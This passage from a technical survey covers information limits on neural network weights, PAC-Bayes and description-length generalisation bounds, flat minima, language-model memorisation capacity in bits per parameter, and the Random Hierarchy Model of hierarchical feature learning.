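The idea of limiting the information in weights goes back to Hinton and van Camp (1993), who proposed it as a way to simplify networks. Imagine that two people have the same images but only one has the labels. She can convey the labels by sending the other person a trained network, with its weights written to limited precision, and then any corrections to its predictions. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) note that the loss with $\beta = 1$ and a KL penalty is the length of this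 message. They add that for typical networks the weights alone would take far more space than the labels, so they care about how the length changes with $\beta$, not about the length itself.

The description length depends on how precisely one has to write the weights, not on how large they are. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that one could in principle store an entire corpus in the digits of a single weight. Weight decay, the common penalty on the squares of the weights, therefore doesn't necessarily limit information.

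### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound relates the same KL divergence to the error on new data (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. Fix a distribution $p(w)$, a number $\lambda > 1/2$ and a small probability $\delta$ before seeing the data. In the version that Achille and colleagues take from McAllester, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $N$ training examples,

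$$L_{test} \le \frac{1}{1-\frac{1}{2\lambda}}\left[L_{train} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\Big(D_{KL}\big(q(w|\mathcal{D})\,\|\,p(w)\big) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)\right],$$

where both losses are averages per example over the noisy weights. With 10,000 examples, zero training loss, $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a divergence of 1,000 nats guarantees a test loss below about 0.20. Memorising 10,000 random ten-way labels takes about 23,000 nats, and the bound is then 4.6, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

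Achille and Soatto use a version that averages over datasets. It is tightest when $p(w) = q(w)$, in which case the average divergence equals $I(w;\mathcal{D})$ and the bound has the same form as their regularised loss. However, they acknowledge that their choice of $p(w)$ makes the bound vacuous because of the undetermined constant. Dziugaite and Roy had used normal distributions instead and obtained informative bounds for deep networks.

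### From the weights to the activations

The central theorem concerns a single layer, $z = Wx$, whose weights have the noise described above. Once the input is fixed, the only randomness left is the noise, which is independent for different components of $z$. It follows that

$$I(x;z) + TC(z) = \sum_i I(x;z_i).$$

The right side adds up the information each component carries about the input on its own. This sum counts information shared by several components more than once, and total correlation is the size of the overcount.

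Achille and Soatto then assume that each component is roughly normally distributed, that the inputs are uncorrelated and not too heavy-tailed, and that every weight has the same noise level $\alpha$. They obtain

$$g(\alpha) \le \frac{I(x;z) + TC(z)}{\dim(z)} \le g(\alpha) + c, \qquad g(\alpha) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 - e^{-\alpha}\right),$$

where $c$ is at most 1 and shrinks in proportion to $1/\dim(x)$. When $\alpha = 0.1$, the random multipliers have a standard deviation of about 0.32 and $g$ is about 1.18 nats. When $\alpha = 1$, the standard deviation is about 1.31 and $g$ is about 0.23 nats. For a layer of 100 units, the sum of the two quantities thus falls from about 118 nats to about 23. (It is safer to work with $\alpha$ than with $\tilde I$ here, because the paper's two formulas relating them differ by a factor of two.)

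For a network of several layers, the data processing inequality gives

$$I(z_L;x) \le \min_{k<L}\ \dim(z_k)\left[g(\alpha^k) + 1\right],$$

so one noisy or narrow layer is enough to limit the information in all later ones. Total correlation does not appear in this bound.

Achille and Soatto conclude that reducing the information in the weights automatically makes representations both more invariant and more disentangled.

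### The experiments

They first tested the prediction about random labels on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on 10,000 images with random labels, using values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. All three switched sharply from memorising the labels completely to underfitting at a similar value of $\beta$, slightly below 1. With the true labels, a network could still fit the data without overfitting much over a wide range of $\beta$ above 1.

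They also randomised a growing share of the labels for 30,000 images and measured $\tilde I$ in networks that had fitted all the labels. It was about 3 nats per image higher with completely random labels than with true ones. A ten-way label contains 2.30 nats, so the two figures are reasonably close given that $\tilde I$ is only an upper bound. If storing a label takes 3 nats by this measure, memorising would no longer lower the loss once $\beta$ exceeded about 0.77, which may partly explain why the transition came before 1.

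In a third test, increasing the number of weights in a network did not raise its test error. Varying $\beta$ did produce the familiar U-shaped curve, with high test error when the weights held too little or too much information. This is good evidence that the information in the weights is a better measure of complexity than the number of weights.

To test invariance, Achille and Soatto covered handwritten digits from MNIST with ten small squares, whose random positions were the nuisance $n$. They estimated $I(z;n)$ by training a second network to tell whether a given pattern of squares belonged with a given representation. As $\beta$ rose, the estimate fell while the information about the digit stayed constant. The estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate, but the trend matches the theory.

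They also trained a network to recognise 40 attributes of faces and reconstructed images from its representation. With a larger $\beta$, the reconstructions kept features such as expression and hair colour but had new backgrounds and hairstyles.

None of these experiments measured total correlation. They support the claims about memorisation and invariance, but the evidence for disentanglement is the one-layer theorem.

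### Does the theorem imply disentanglement?

The theorem controls a sum, so total correlation could rise as long as $I(x;z)$ fell by more. Consider a layer with 100 units and a large number of uncorrelated inputs. In one version, the units' weight vectors are orthogonal, so each unit computes something different. In the other, all 100 units have the same weight vector and differ only in their noise. If everything is roughly normal, one can calculate both quantities, in nats:

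| Weight vectors | $\alpha$ | $I(x;z)$ | $TC(z)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.1 | 117.6 | about 0 | 117.6 |
| Identical | 0.1 | 3.4 | 114.2 | 117.6 |
| Orthogonal | 1 | 22.9 | about 0 | 22.9 |
| Identical | 1 | 2.0 | 20.9 | 22.9 |

By Achille and Soatto's measure, the weights in the last row hold less information than those in the first, because $\tilde I$ depends only on the noise. Yet the layer in the first row is almost perfectly disentangled by their definition, and the layer in the last row is not. More noise does reduce total correlation when the weight vectors are fixed, but training also determines the vectors. If the label depended on a single number, training might well make the vectors identical, since later layers could average the copies to cancel some of the noise.

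The assumption that inputs are uncorrelated also matters. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and so are the activations that reach most later layers. In the extreme case where 1,000 equally weighted inputs are all copies of one normally distributed number, the noise would mostly average out, and at $\alpha = 1$ each unit would carry more than 3 nats instead of 0.23.

The result on total correlation is difficult to extend to several layers because total correlation has no equivalent of the data processing inequality. A layer can't create information about the input, but it can create dependence between the components of its output by copying one number into two of them.

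Total correlation also depends on the noise. If the noise is switched off after training, any unit in the identical version determines all the others exactly, and the total correlation is infinite. This matters because people who use a representation usually want the noise-free version. As described earlier, stronger penalties in some VAEs had opposite effects on the noisy and noise-free versions. On a coloured version of dSprites, Locatello and colleagues found that the total correlation of the noise-free vectors generally rose with the penalty in every method they plotted except DIP-VAE-I.

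Even zero total correlation would not mean that each component corresponds to one factor, as the 45-degree rotation showed. The theorem therefore does not explain why a network would have separate components for an object's shape and colour.

The case for invariance is better, although the bound is loose for layers of realistic size. The representation in the MNIST experiment had 9,408 numbers. If the one-layer formula applied to this representation, the bound would be over 2,000 nats at $\alpha = 1$, while identifying a digit takes at most 2.3 nats. Achille and Soatto measured less nuisance information than the theoretical limit, though their measurements followed a similar trend.

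### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

Few people train networks with an explicit penalty on $I(w;\mathcal{D})$. Achille and Soatto argue that ordinary training limits this information anyway, because stochastic gradient descent tends to find flat minima, where changing the weights slightly hardly changes the loss. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had argued in 1997 that one can write such weights with fewer digits. In Achille and Soatto's model, the best noise level for each weight satisfies

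$$\alpha_i \propto \frac{\beta}{w_i^2\,\mathcal{H}_{ii}},$$

where $\mathcal{H}_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Lower curvature allows more noise, and hence less information. They derive an upper bound on $\tilde I$ that depends on the size of the weights and on the total curvature, which is the sum of these second derivatives.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected that the flatness of a minimum can change while the network computes the same function. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged. They proved that this rescaling can make the largest curvature at almost any minimum arbitrarily large. If flatness instead means the volume of the surrounding region where the loss is nearly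 constant, every minimum in such a network is infinitely flat.

Consider a network with two weights that outputs $w_2\max(0, w_1x)$, trained with squared error on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$:

| | $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 1$ | $w_1 = 10$, $w_2 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Second derivatives of the loss | 2 and 2 | 0.02 and 200 |
| Total curvature | 4 | about 200 |
| $w_i^2\mathcal{H}_{ii}$ | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

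Both settings give the same function, yet one minimum is about 50 times sharper than the other.

Achille and Soatto reply that their theorem shows only that flat minima have low information, not that minima with low information are flat, so sharp minima that generalise are not counterexamples. The last row of the table suggests a stronger reply, since the products $w_i^2\mathcal{H}_{ii}$ are the same in both columns. Because multiplicative noise scales with the weights, the best noise levels and $\tilde I$ are also the same. This form of the objection therefore does not apply to their measure of information, though it does apply to their upper bound on that measure, which uses total curvature. For other changes of parameters, they note that one would have to account for the constant $C$.

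Dinh and colleagues traced the problem to the step from KL divergence to flatness, because only flatness depends on the choice of parameters. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had also been cautious about this step. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), they argued that a short description requires a minimum to be equally flat for every parameter.

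Later researchers have tried to improve the definition of flatness. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures distance between weights using the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much a small change in the weights alters the network's predictions, so the resulting sharpness does not depend on the parametrisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that flatness was again associated with generalisation when measured in earlier ways that share this property, but it argues that how sharp a minimum should be depends on the complexity of the function the network has to learn. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites experiments in which flatter minima seemed to generalise worse. Flatness is therefore at best a rough guide to how well a network generalises.

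Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, separate the part of the KL divergence that matters for predictions from the part that doesn't. Write $Q$ for the distribution of trained weights and $P$ for the fixed one, and let $\pi_Q$ and $\pi_P$ be the distributions over input–output functions that they produce. Then

$$D_{KL}(Q\|P) = D_{KL}(\pi_Q\|\pi_P) + \mathbb{E}_{k\sim\pi_Q}\,D_{KL}\big(Q(\cdot|k)\,\|\,P(\cdot|k)\big).$$

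The first term concerns which function $k$ the network computes. The second concerns which of the many equivalent weight settings implements it, a choice that doesn't affect any prediction. Suppose a layer has 100 distinct hidden units and $P$ gives every ordering of them the same probability, but $Q$ always uses the same ordering. This alone adds $\log_2 100!$, or about 525 bits, to the second term. Honavar and colleagues prove that the first term is the lowest divergence that any distribution of weights with the same predictions could have. It is therefore a better candidate for measuring what a network has learned from its data, though it would be hard to calculate for a large network.

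### Later versions of the theory

In the 2019 paper, Achille and colleagues dropped the assumption that the weights of a trained network are random, and instead used noise to measure the information in them. For a chosen $p(w)$ and each $\beta$, they find the distribution $Q$ around the trained weights that minimises the training loss plus $\beta D_{KL}(Q\|p)$, and define the information in the weights as the divergence at that minimum. If both distributions are normal, this information depends mainly on the curvature of the loss, which the Fisher information matrix approximates in a well-trained network.

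The "effective information" in the activations is, similarly, the information about the input that remains after adding the hypothetical noise to the weights. This definition avoids the infinite mutual information that undermined earlier work on activations. It is also compatible with the fact that one can often reconstruct an image from a classifier's last layer. The activations may still contain the image's details, but Achille and colleagues argue that the network isn't using them if they disappear under changes to the weights that hardly affect its output.

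The later paper shows, using several approximations, that lowering the Fisher information of the weights lowers the effective information in the activations, and concludes that the network becomes effectively invariant to nuisances. Unlike the earlier paper, it does not claim that the representation becomes disentangled.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training keeps information low. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, smaller batches, which make gradient descent noisier, led to lower Fisher information after 30 passes through the data. Networks trained on fewer of the ten classes also had lower Fisher information. But Fisher information can be a very poor estimate of $I(w;\mathcal{D})$. In a toy problem simple enough to calculate both, the normal-distribution measure gave 4,000 to 5,000 nats, while the mutual information was about 4 nats. Both fell as the batches got smaller. Achille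 and colleagues accept that flatness alone may not explain generalisation, and that it also matters how much the final weights would move if the dataset changed slightly.

Two recent papers develop the link between compression and complexity without relying on the claim about total correlation. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) extends the description-length argument to networks in which many weight settings fit the data equally well. The code length depends on the local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the allowed loss decreases. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses Achille and Soatto's bound on the information in representations as a step in a PAC-Bayes argument.

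Some of the closest recent evidence on the geometry of representations involves weight decay. *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces* (2026) cites findings that weight decay makes activations vary more evenly in all directions and makes the directions for different classes closer to orthogonal. It cautions that these results are observational and that weight decay seems to act through several mechanisms. A network could also give red squares and blue squares orthogonal directions without having a direction for colour, so orthogonal classes do not imply separate factors.

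## How much information do the weights of a language model hold?

Achille and Soatto's estimate of the information in a network's weights includes an arbitrary constant, so researchers can use it to compare two networks but not to find a total for either. Researchers who want a total for a language model have asked how many bits its weights can store, how short a file could reproduce the trained model, and how much structure a learner with limited computing time could extract from the training data. These are different quantities, since for a model that has memorised random strings, the first two might be millions of bits and the third close to zero.

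### Storage capacity

Measuring capacity requires training data with a known amount of information. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used invented people, each with a random name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Apart from the name, these details have about $2\times10^{14}$ possible combinations, so they contain 47.6 bits per person. For 10 million people, specifying which of 160 million possible names occur adds about 4 bits per person, for a total of about 516 million bits.

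Allen-Zhu and Li turned the details into short biographies and trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on them from scratch. They added up each model's loss on only the names and facts, ignoring stock wording such as "was born on", and calculated how many bits the weights must hold to predict that well. For example, if a model gives a person's employer a probability of 1/2, where a random guess among 263 employers would give 1/263, it has learned about 7 bits.

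When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, capacity peaked at about 2 bits per parameter and never exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the facts about the 10 million people takes about 258 million parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity peaked at about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. When the training data contained seven irrelevant tokens for every useful one and each fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. With a special token in front of the useful text, it fell by only a factor of 2.

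Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, defined memorisation by comparing the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the data. The "unintended memorisation" of a text $x$ is

$$\log_2 \max\{p_{model}(x),\, p_{ref}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{ref}(x).$$

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the trained model needs 220, it has memorised none.

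"How much do language models memorize?" (Morris et al., 2025) measures capacity using strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token has 11 bits of entropy, so a string has 704, and there are no patterns to generalise from. The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 architecture and 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of different sizes, and took the most each model memorised as its capacity. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added little. The paper usually gives the figure as about 3.6. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings.

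Repetition may explain part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings per step, which would show each of 36,000 strings about 57,000 times. However, Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that training beyond 1,000 exposures would help much. Their models also had to learn facts from varied sentences rather than fixed strings.

Estimates of capacity per parameter vary with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter for its transformers on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2.00 bits per parameter for a small set of extra weights added to the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they can recall, cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Because these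 values vary so much, size estimates of this kind would need calibrating on models of known size.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) found that the smallest vector dimension that allowed perfect memorisation grew only logarithmically with the number of items. This trend can't continue indefinitely if the items are independent, because each one adds a fixed number of bits. At fixed depth and precision, the number of parameters must eventually grow in proportion to the number of items.

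### Capacity compared with the training set

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store

$$8\times10^9 \times 3.6 = 28.8\times10^9 \text{ bits} = 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model of this size whose 15 trillion training tokens take up about 7 terabytes. That is about 1,900 times the model's capacity, or 3,500 times if the capacity is 2 bits per parameter. Even compressed, the text would take up over 5 terabytes if a good model needs 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token.

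A model of this size cannot have stored most of its training text word for word, but it could still have stored passages that occur many times. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from the web text in their experiments. With enough of this text, their models completed training passages correctly about as often as passages they had never seen, which suggests that the correct completions came from generalisation. This result does not apply to text that is repeated often in the training data, such as a famous speech that appears on thousands of websites.

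Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined. They estimate that these sources total about 20.5 billion words, so the claim is true only if the text averages less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. That is possible, but nobody has measured the average.

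### How a short description limits overfitting

The length of a file that reproduces a trained model is an upper bound on how much information that model actually holds. It also gives a guarantee about new data, closely related to the PAC-Bayes bound in the previous section. Suppose people agree on a code for models before seeing the data. At most $2^\ell$ models can have a code of $\ell$ bits. Any one of them might fit the training examples better than it deserves through luck. If there are $m$ independent examples and the loss varies over a range of width $\Delta$, the probability that the training loss of a given model is too low by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2m\epsilon^2/\Delta^2}$. Multiplying by $2^\ell$ covers all the models. Setting the result equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives

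$$L_{test} \le L_{train} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ell\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an error rate measured on 10,000 examples with $\delta = 0.05$, a 1,000-bit model can have a test error at most 0.19 above its training error. For a 100,000-bit model the extra term exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous.

This formula is hard to apply to language models because their loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a document are not independent. The loss is unlimited because a model can give a token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) limited the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, and they treated each document as one example. A dataset has far fewer documents than tokens, so they had to compress the model extremely.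 They started from random weights, which a short seed can reproduce, and trained only a short vector that a fixed procedure expands into changes to the weights.

For a compressed version of GPT-2 small, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for uniform guessing. The bound for an ordinary GPT-2 small was 70.76, although its loss on held-out text was 4.35. The compressed model had a held-out loss of 10.53 and often wrote ungrammatical text, so the guarantee applied to a much worse model than those used in practice.

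Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents as examples. This gave them enough examples to use ordinary pretrained models and compress the weights afterwards by rounding. They rounded the LLaMA2 weights to 2 bits each and used a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Examples | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
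|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, compressed during training | Documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, compressed after training | Tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B | Tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Because the bound counts tokens, it applies only to the contexts in the dataset, with the next token redrawn for each, and not to new contexts. Among the LLaMA2 models, the bound gets worse with size because the code gets longer while the dataset stays the same. The 70-billion-parameter model's code is about ten times as long as the smallest model's.

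### Why larger models can have better bounds

In practice, developers often train larger models on more data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. They also took account of how much the loss varies between tokens. Let $C$ be the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, $V$ the vocabulary size and $\Sigma$ a measure of the variation in the loss. Leaving out a negligible term, their bound on the expected loss minus the training loss is

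$$C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{loss added by rounding the weights}.$$

The estimated total is about 1.8 nats per token for 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. For comparison, the training loss is about 2 nats per token, and uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11.

They evaluated the bound for the Pythia models with weights rounded to 4 bits, leaving out the 12-billion-parameter model because its rounding failed. The bound improved with model size. At a fixed number of bits per parameter, $C$ stays the same, so the improvement came from lower training loss, less variation in the loss and less damage from rounding.

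Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much the models had learned by adding up the amount by which the loss on each new training token exceeded the final model's loss. This total grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, which suggests that larger models need fewer bits per parameter. But Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, point out that this total isn't the length of any file from which someone could rebuild the model. They constructed a code that does allow this:

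1. The sender and the receiver start with the same "student" model and random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of candidate training batches from the student.
2. The sender also has a "teacher" model trained on real data, and uses it to choose a batch from the list. The choice rule makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the batch's number. This takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's.
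4. Both train their copy of the student on the batch, then repeat the process.

When the teacher and student agree, the message takes very few bits, however unpredictable the text is. For compute-optimal models, the code took close to 1 bit per parameter, and less as the models grew. Going from 4 bits per parameter to 1 reduces the term $C\ln V$ from about 1.5 nats to 0.37. If the capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter also applies to these models, they hold less than a third of what they could.

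Larger models also needed shorter codes than smaller ones to reach the same loss, the opposite of what one would expect from counting parameters. However, the code describes the student rather than a model trained directly on real data. It also includes information the student learned early and later forgot, so a shorter code may exist.

A held-out test is a simpler way than a compression bound to find out how well a model will do on similar data. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) shows that two sets of extra weights with equal errors get the same guarantee from held-out data, even if one is a thousand bits and the other a million. Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why a model generalises.

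### Complexity from the volume of good weights

The local learning coefficient $\lambda$, mentioned in the previous section, is another measure of description length. It comes from singular learning theory, which studies models in which many weight settings give the same predictions. Near the trained weights, the volume of weight settings that raise the loss by at most $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ decreases. With $n$ training examples, describing the weights precisely enough takes about $\lambda\log_2 n$ bits, so a smaller $\lambda$ means a shorter description.

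If the loss rises in every direction away from the minimum, as in ordinary regression, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. It can be much lower in a neural network. The network $w_2\max(0, w_1x)$ from the previous section fits its example perfectly whenever $w_1w_2 = 1$ and both weights are positive. Moving along this curve does not change the loss, so the loss rises in only one of the two directions, and $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1. With a million such examples, the description takes about 10 bits instead of 20.

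Urdshals found that networks with larger estimated coefficients tended to be harder to compress with practical methods, as the theory predicts. However, the formula holds in the limit of large datasets, and an estimate of $\lambda$ does not by itself provide a file that reproduces the model, so the estimate can't simply replace $\ell$ in the bounds above.

### Structure that a limited learner can extract

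A model can have a long code because it learned many useful regularities or because it memorised noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) tries to separate the two with epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. The definition uses programs that run within a given time limit and assign probabilities to the data. Epiplexity is the length of the program that minimises the sum of its own length and the bits needed to encode the data with it. Those encoding bits are the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to the learner.

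Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. A short program can reproduce the output, so the output's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it) is low. But a learner who doesn't have time to find the seed can't predict the bits better than by guessing. For this learner, the data has about a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity.

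This also qualifies the data processing inequality. A calculation cannot create Shannon information, but it can expose structure that a learner couldn't have found alone. The order of the data can matter for the same reason. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard, so a learner may gain more from seeing the primes first.

Qiu and colleagues used the length of their code to estimate epiplexity. They trained models for one pass on several datasets of 5 billion tokens each. Random strings and simple repeating strings produced short codes, images produced longer ones, and text produced the longest, even though the images had higher entropy than the text. Another architecture or time limit could give a different value. A high value does not show that the structure is useful for any particular task, although *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports that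 its estimates track performance on later tasks.

### Where the information is and what it does

The total number of bits doesn't show which weights hold the information. Allen-Zhu and Li removed every feedforward block from some models, which still stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, so attention layers can store facts too. Models that divided their feedforward weights among 32 "experts" used only 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time, but their capacity fell by a factor of 1.3.

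Memorised text is also difficult to separate from shared structure. In their web text experiments, Morris and colleagues used a reference model whose training data included the smaller model's training set. If both models had memorised the same passage, the formula could give a memorisation of zero. A reference model that had never seen the passage would avoid this problem, but it might lack general knowledge that the smaller model had learned.

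Compressing a model's weights gives some indirect evidence of how much information they hold. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models on number sequences from short formulas and on random sequences, then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. Accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences. Patterns may therefore need less precise weights than memorised details, although the task was synthetic and used separate models for each kind of sequence.

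A short description of a model also doesn't guarantee that its activations are disentangled. If we ignore the rescaling steps, we can rotate a transformer's residual stream and adjust the surrounding matrices without changing any prediction. If a short random seed generates the rotation, the file that describes the model hardly gets longer, but the total correlation and the MIG can change substantially.

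Achille and Soatto predict that less information in the weights makes activations insensitive to nuisances. This prediction is harder to rule out in this way, since a rotation doesn't change the information in the whole vector. One could test it by comparing the activations of Qiu and colleagues' larger and smaller models at the same loss, because their code lengths differ.

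## Why would a deep network learn features in a hierarchy?

The best-known evidence that networks build complex features from simple ones comes from image classifiers. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found the images that most strongly activated units in a network that classifies photographs, and traced each activation back to the pixels responsible. Units in early layers responded to edges and corners, units in middle layers to textures, and units in later layers to parts of objects, such as dogs' faces.

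These pictures show what activates a unit, but not which features determine the network's answer. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly classified the images by shape, while networks trained on ordinary photographs mostly classified them by texture. Training on images with randomised textures made networks rely more on shape. A deep network therefore doesn't necessarily recognise an object by assembling its parts, even if some of its units respond to those parts. To study when training does produce a hierarchy, researchers use artificial data with a hierarchy they know exactly.

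### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of classification tasks called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each class expands into a string of $s$ high-level symbols, each of these expands into $s$ lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels, producing an input of $d = s^L$ symbols. Every class and every symbol has $m$ interchangeable expansions, or synonyms, all equally likely. These rules are drawn at random once and then fixed. No string of $s$ symbols can come from two parents, so every input has exactly one class. The network is trained only on the bottom strings and their classes.

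For example, let there be 4 classes, with $m = 4$, $s = 2$, $L = 3$ and four symbols at each level. The class expands into two symbols, then four, then eight. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among four expansions, so each class has $4^7 = 16{,}384$ inputs and the whole task has 65,536. With $n_c$ classes, the general formula is

$$P_{max} = n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}.$$

In this example, the inputs include every possible string of eight symbols. Replacing one symbol at random changes the hidden symbol above it with probability 0.8 on average, and each change carries up to the next level with the same average probability. The class therefore changes about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). A network needs the whole input to classify accurately, so it can't rely on a shortcut like texture in photographs.

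### How a network can find the synonyms

Suppose the pairs $ab$ and $cd$ are both expansions of a hidden symbol $X$. The class affects the pair only through $X$, so once $X$ is fixed, whether it becomes $ab$ or $cd$ doesn't depend on the class. The four classes therefore occur in the same proportions among inputs that start with $ab$ as among inputs that start with $cd$. Pairs from a different hidden symbol will usually have different class proportions, because the rules are random.

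A learner can therefore sort the 16 possible pairs of symbols into four groups by counting how often each pair occurs with each class, without seeing the hidden symbols. Replacing every pair with its group shortens the input from eight symbols to four. The learner can then repeat the process until only the class remains.

The number of examples this takes depends on when the real differences in proportions become larger than the errors from sampling:

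- **Real differences.** Three choices lead from a class to the pair at a given position, which makes $4^3 = 64$ equally likely paths. They end at 16 pairs, so each pair gets 4 paths on average. If the paths were independent, this number would typically vary by $\sqrt{4} = 2$, or half the average.
- **Sampling errors.** With $P$ examples, each combination of a class and a pair appears $P/64$ times on average. When $P$ is 256, this is 4 times, and the count is again typically off by half.

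The two are equal at 256 examples. In general, for a vocabulary of $v$ symbols, the relative sizes are $(m^L/mv)^{-1/2}$ and $(P/n_c m v)^{-1/2}$. Setting them equal gives

$$P^* \simeq n_c\, m^L,$$

in which the vocabulary size has cancelled out. The formula holds for large $m$, so 256 is only a rough figure for this example, but it is 0.4 percent of the possible inputs. Once the learner has grouped the pairs, the remaining task has one level fewer and needs only about 64 examples, so anyone with enough data for the bottom level has enough for the rest.

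Gradient descent can do this grouping without an explicit counting step. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer network that takes only one pair as input. The first gradient update changes the weights in proportion to the counts described above, so with enough data, synonyms get nearly the same hidden activations.

### Deep and shallow networks

In experiments with convolutional networks of $L+1$ layers, test error stayed near chance until the number of examples approached $n_c m^L$, then dropped sharply. Fully connected networks with more than $L$ layers behaved similarly. Since $m^L = d^{\,\ln m/\ln s}$, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of the input length $d$. When $m = 4$ and $s = 2$, it grows as $d^2$.

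Two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to $P_{max}$, which grows exponentially with the input length. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this with inputs of four symbols, where $P_{max}$ is $v^4$ and deep networks need $v^3$, so the much larger gap for longer inputs is a plausible extrapolation. Depth alone was not enough, because deep networks also needed exponentially many examples under "lazy" training, in which the weights move so little that the internal features hardly change.

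To test whether the trained networks had found the synonyms, the researchers replaced every pair in an input with a synonym and measured how much each layer's activations changed, relative to the difference between two unrelated inputs. With few training examples, the swap changed the activations about as much as replacing the whole input did. With about $n_c m^L$ examples, the second and later layers became almost insensitive to the swap. Layers from the third onwards also became insensitive to swaps one level up, and so on, so that the layers matched the levels of the data.

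The choice of synonym is a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense, because it affects the input but is independent of the class. In the example with 65,536 possible inputs, each input contains 16 bits. A network that discarded the choice of synonym at each level would keep 8 bits, then 4, then the 2 bits that identify the class.

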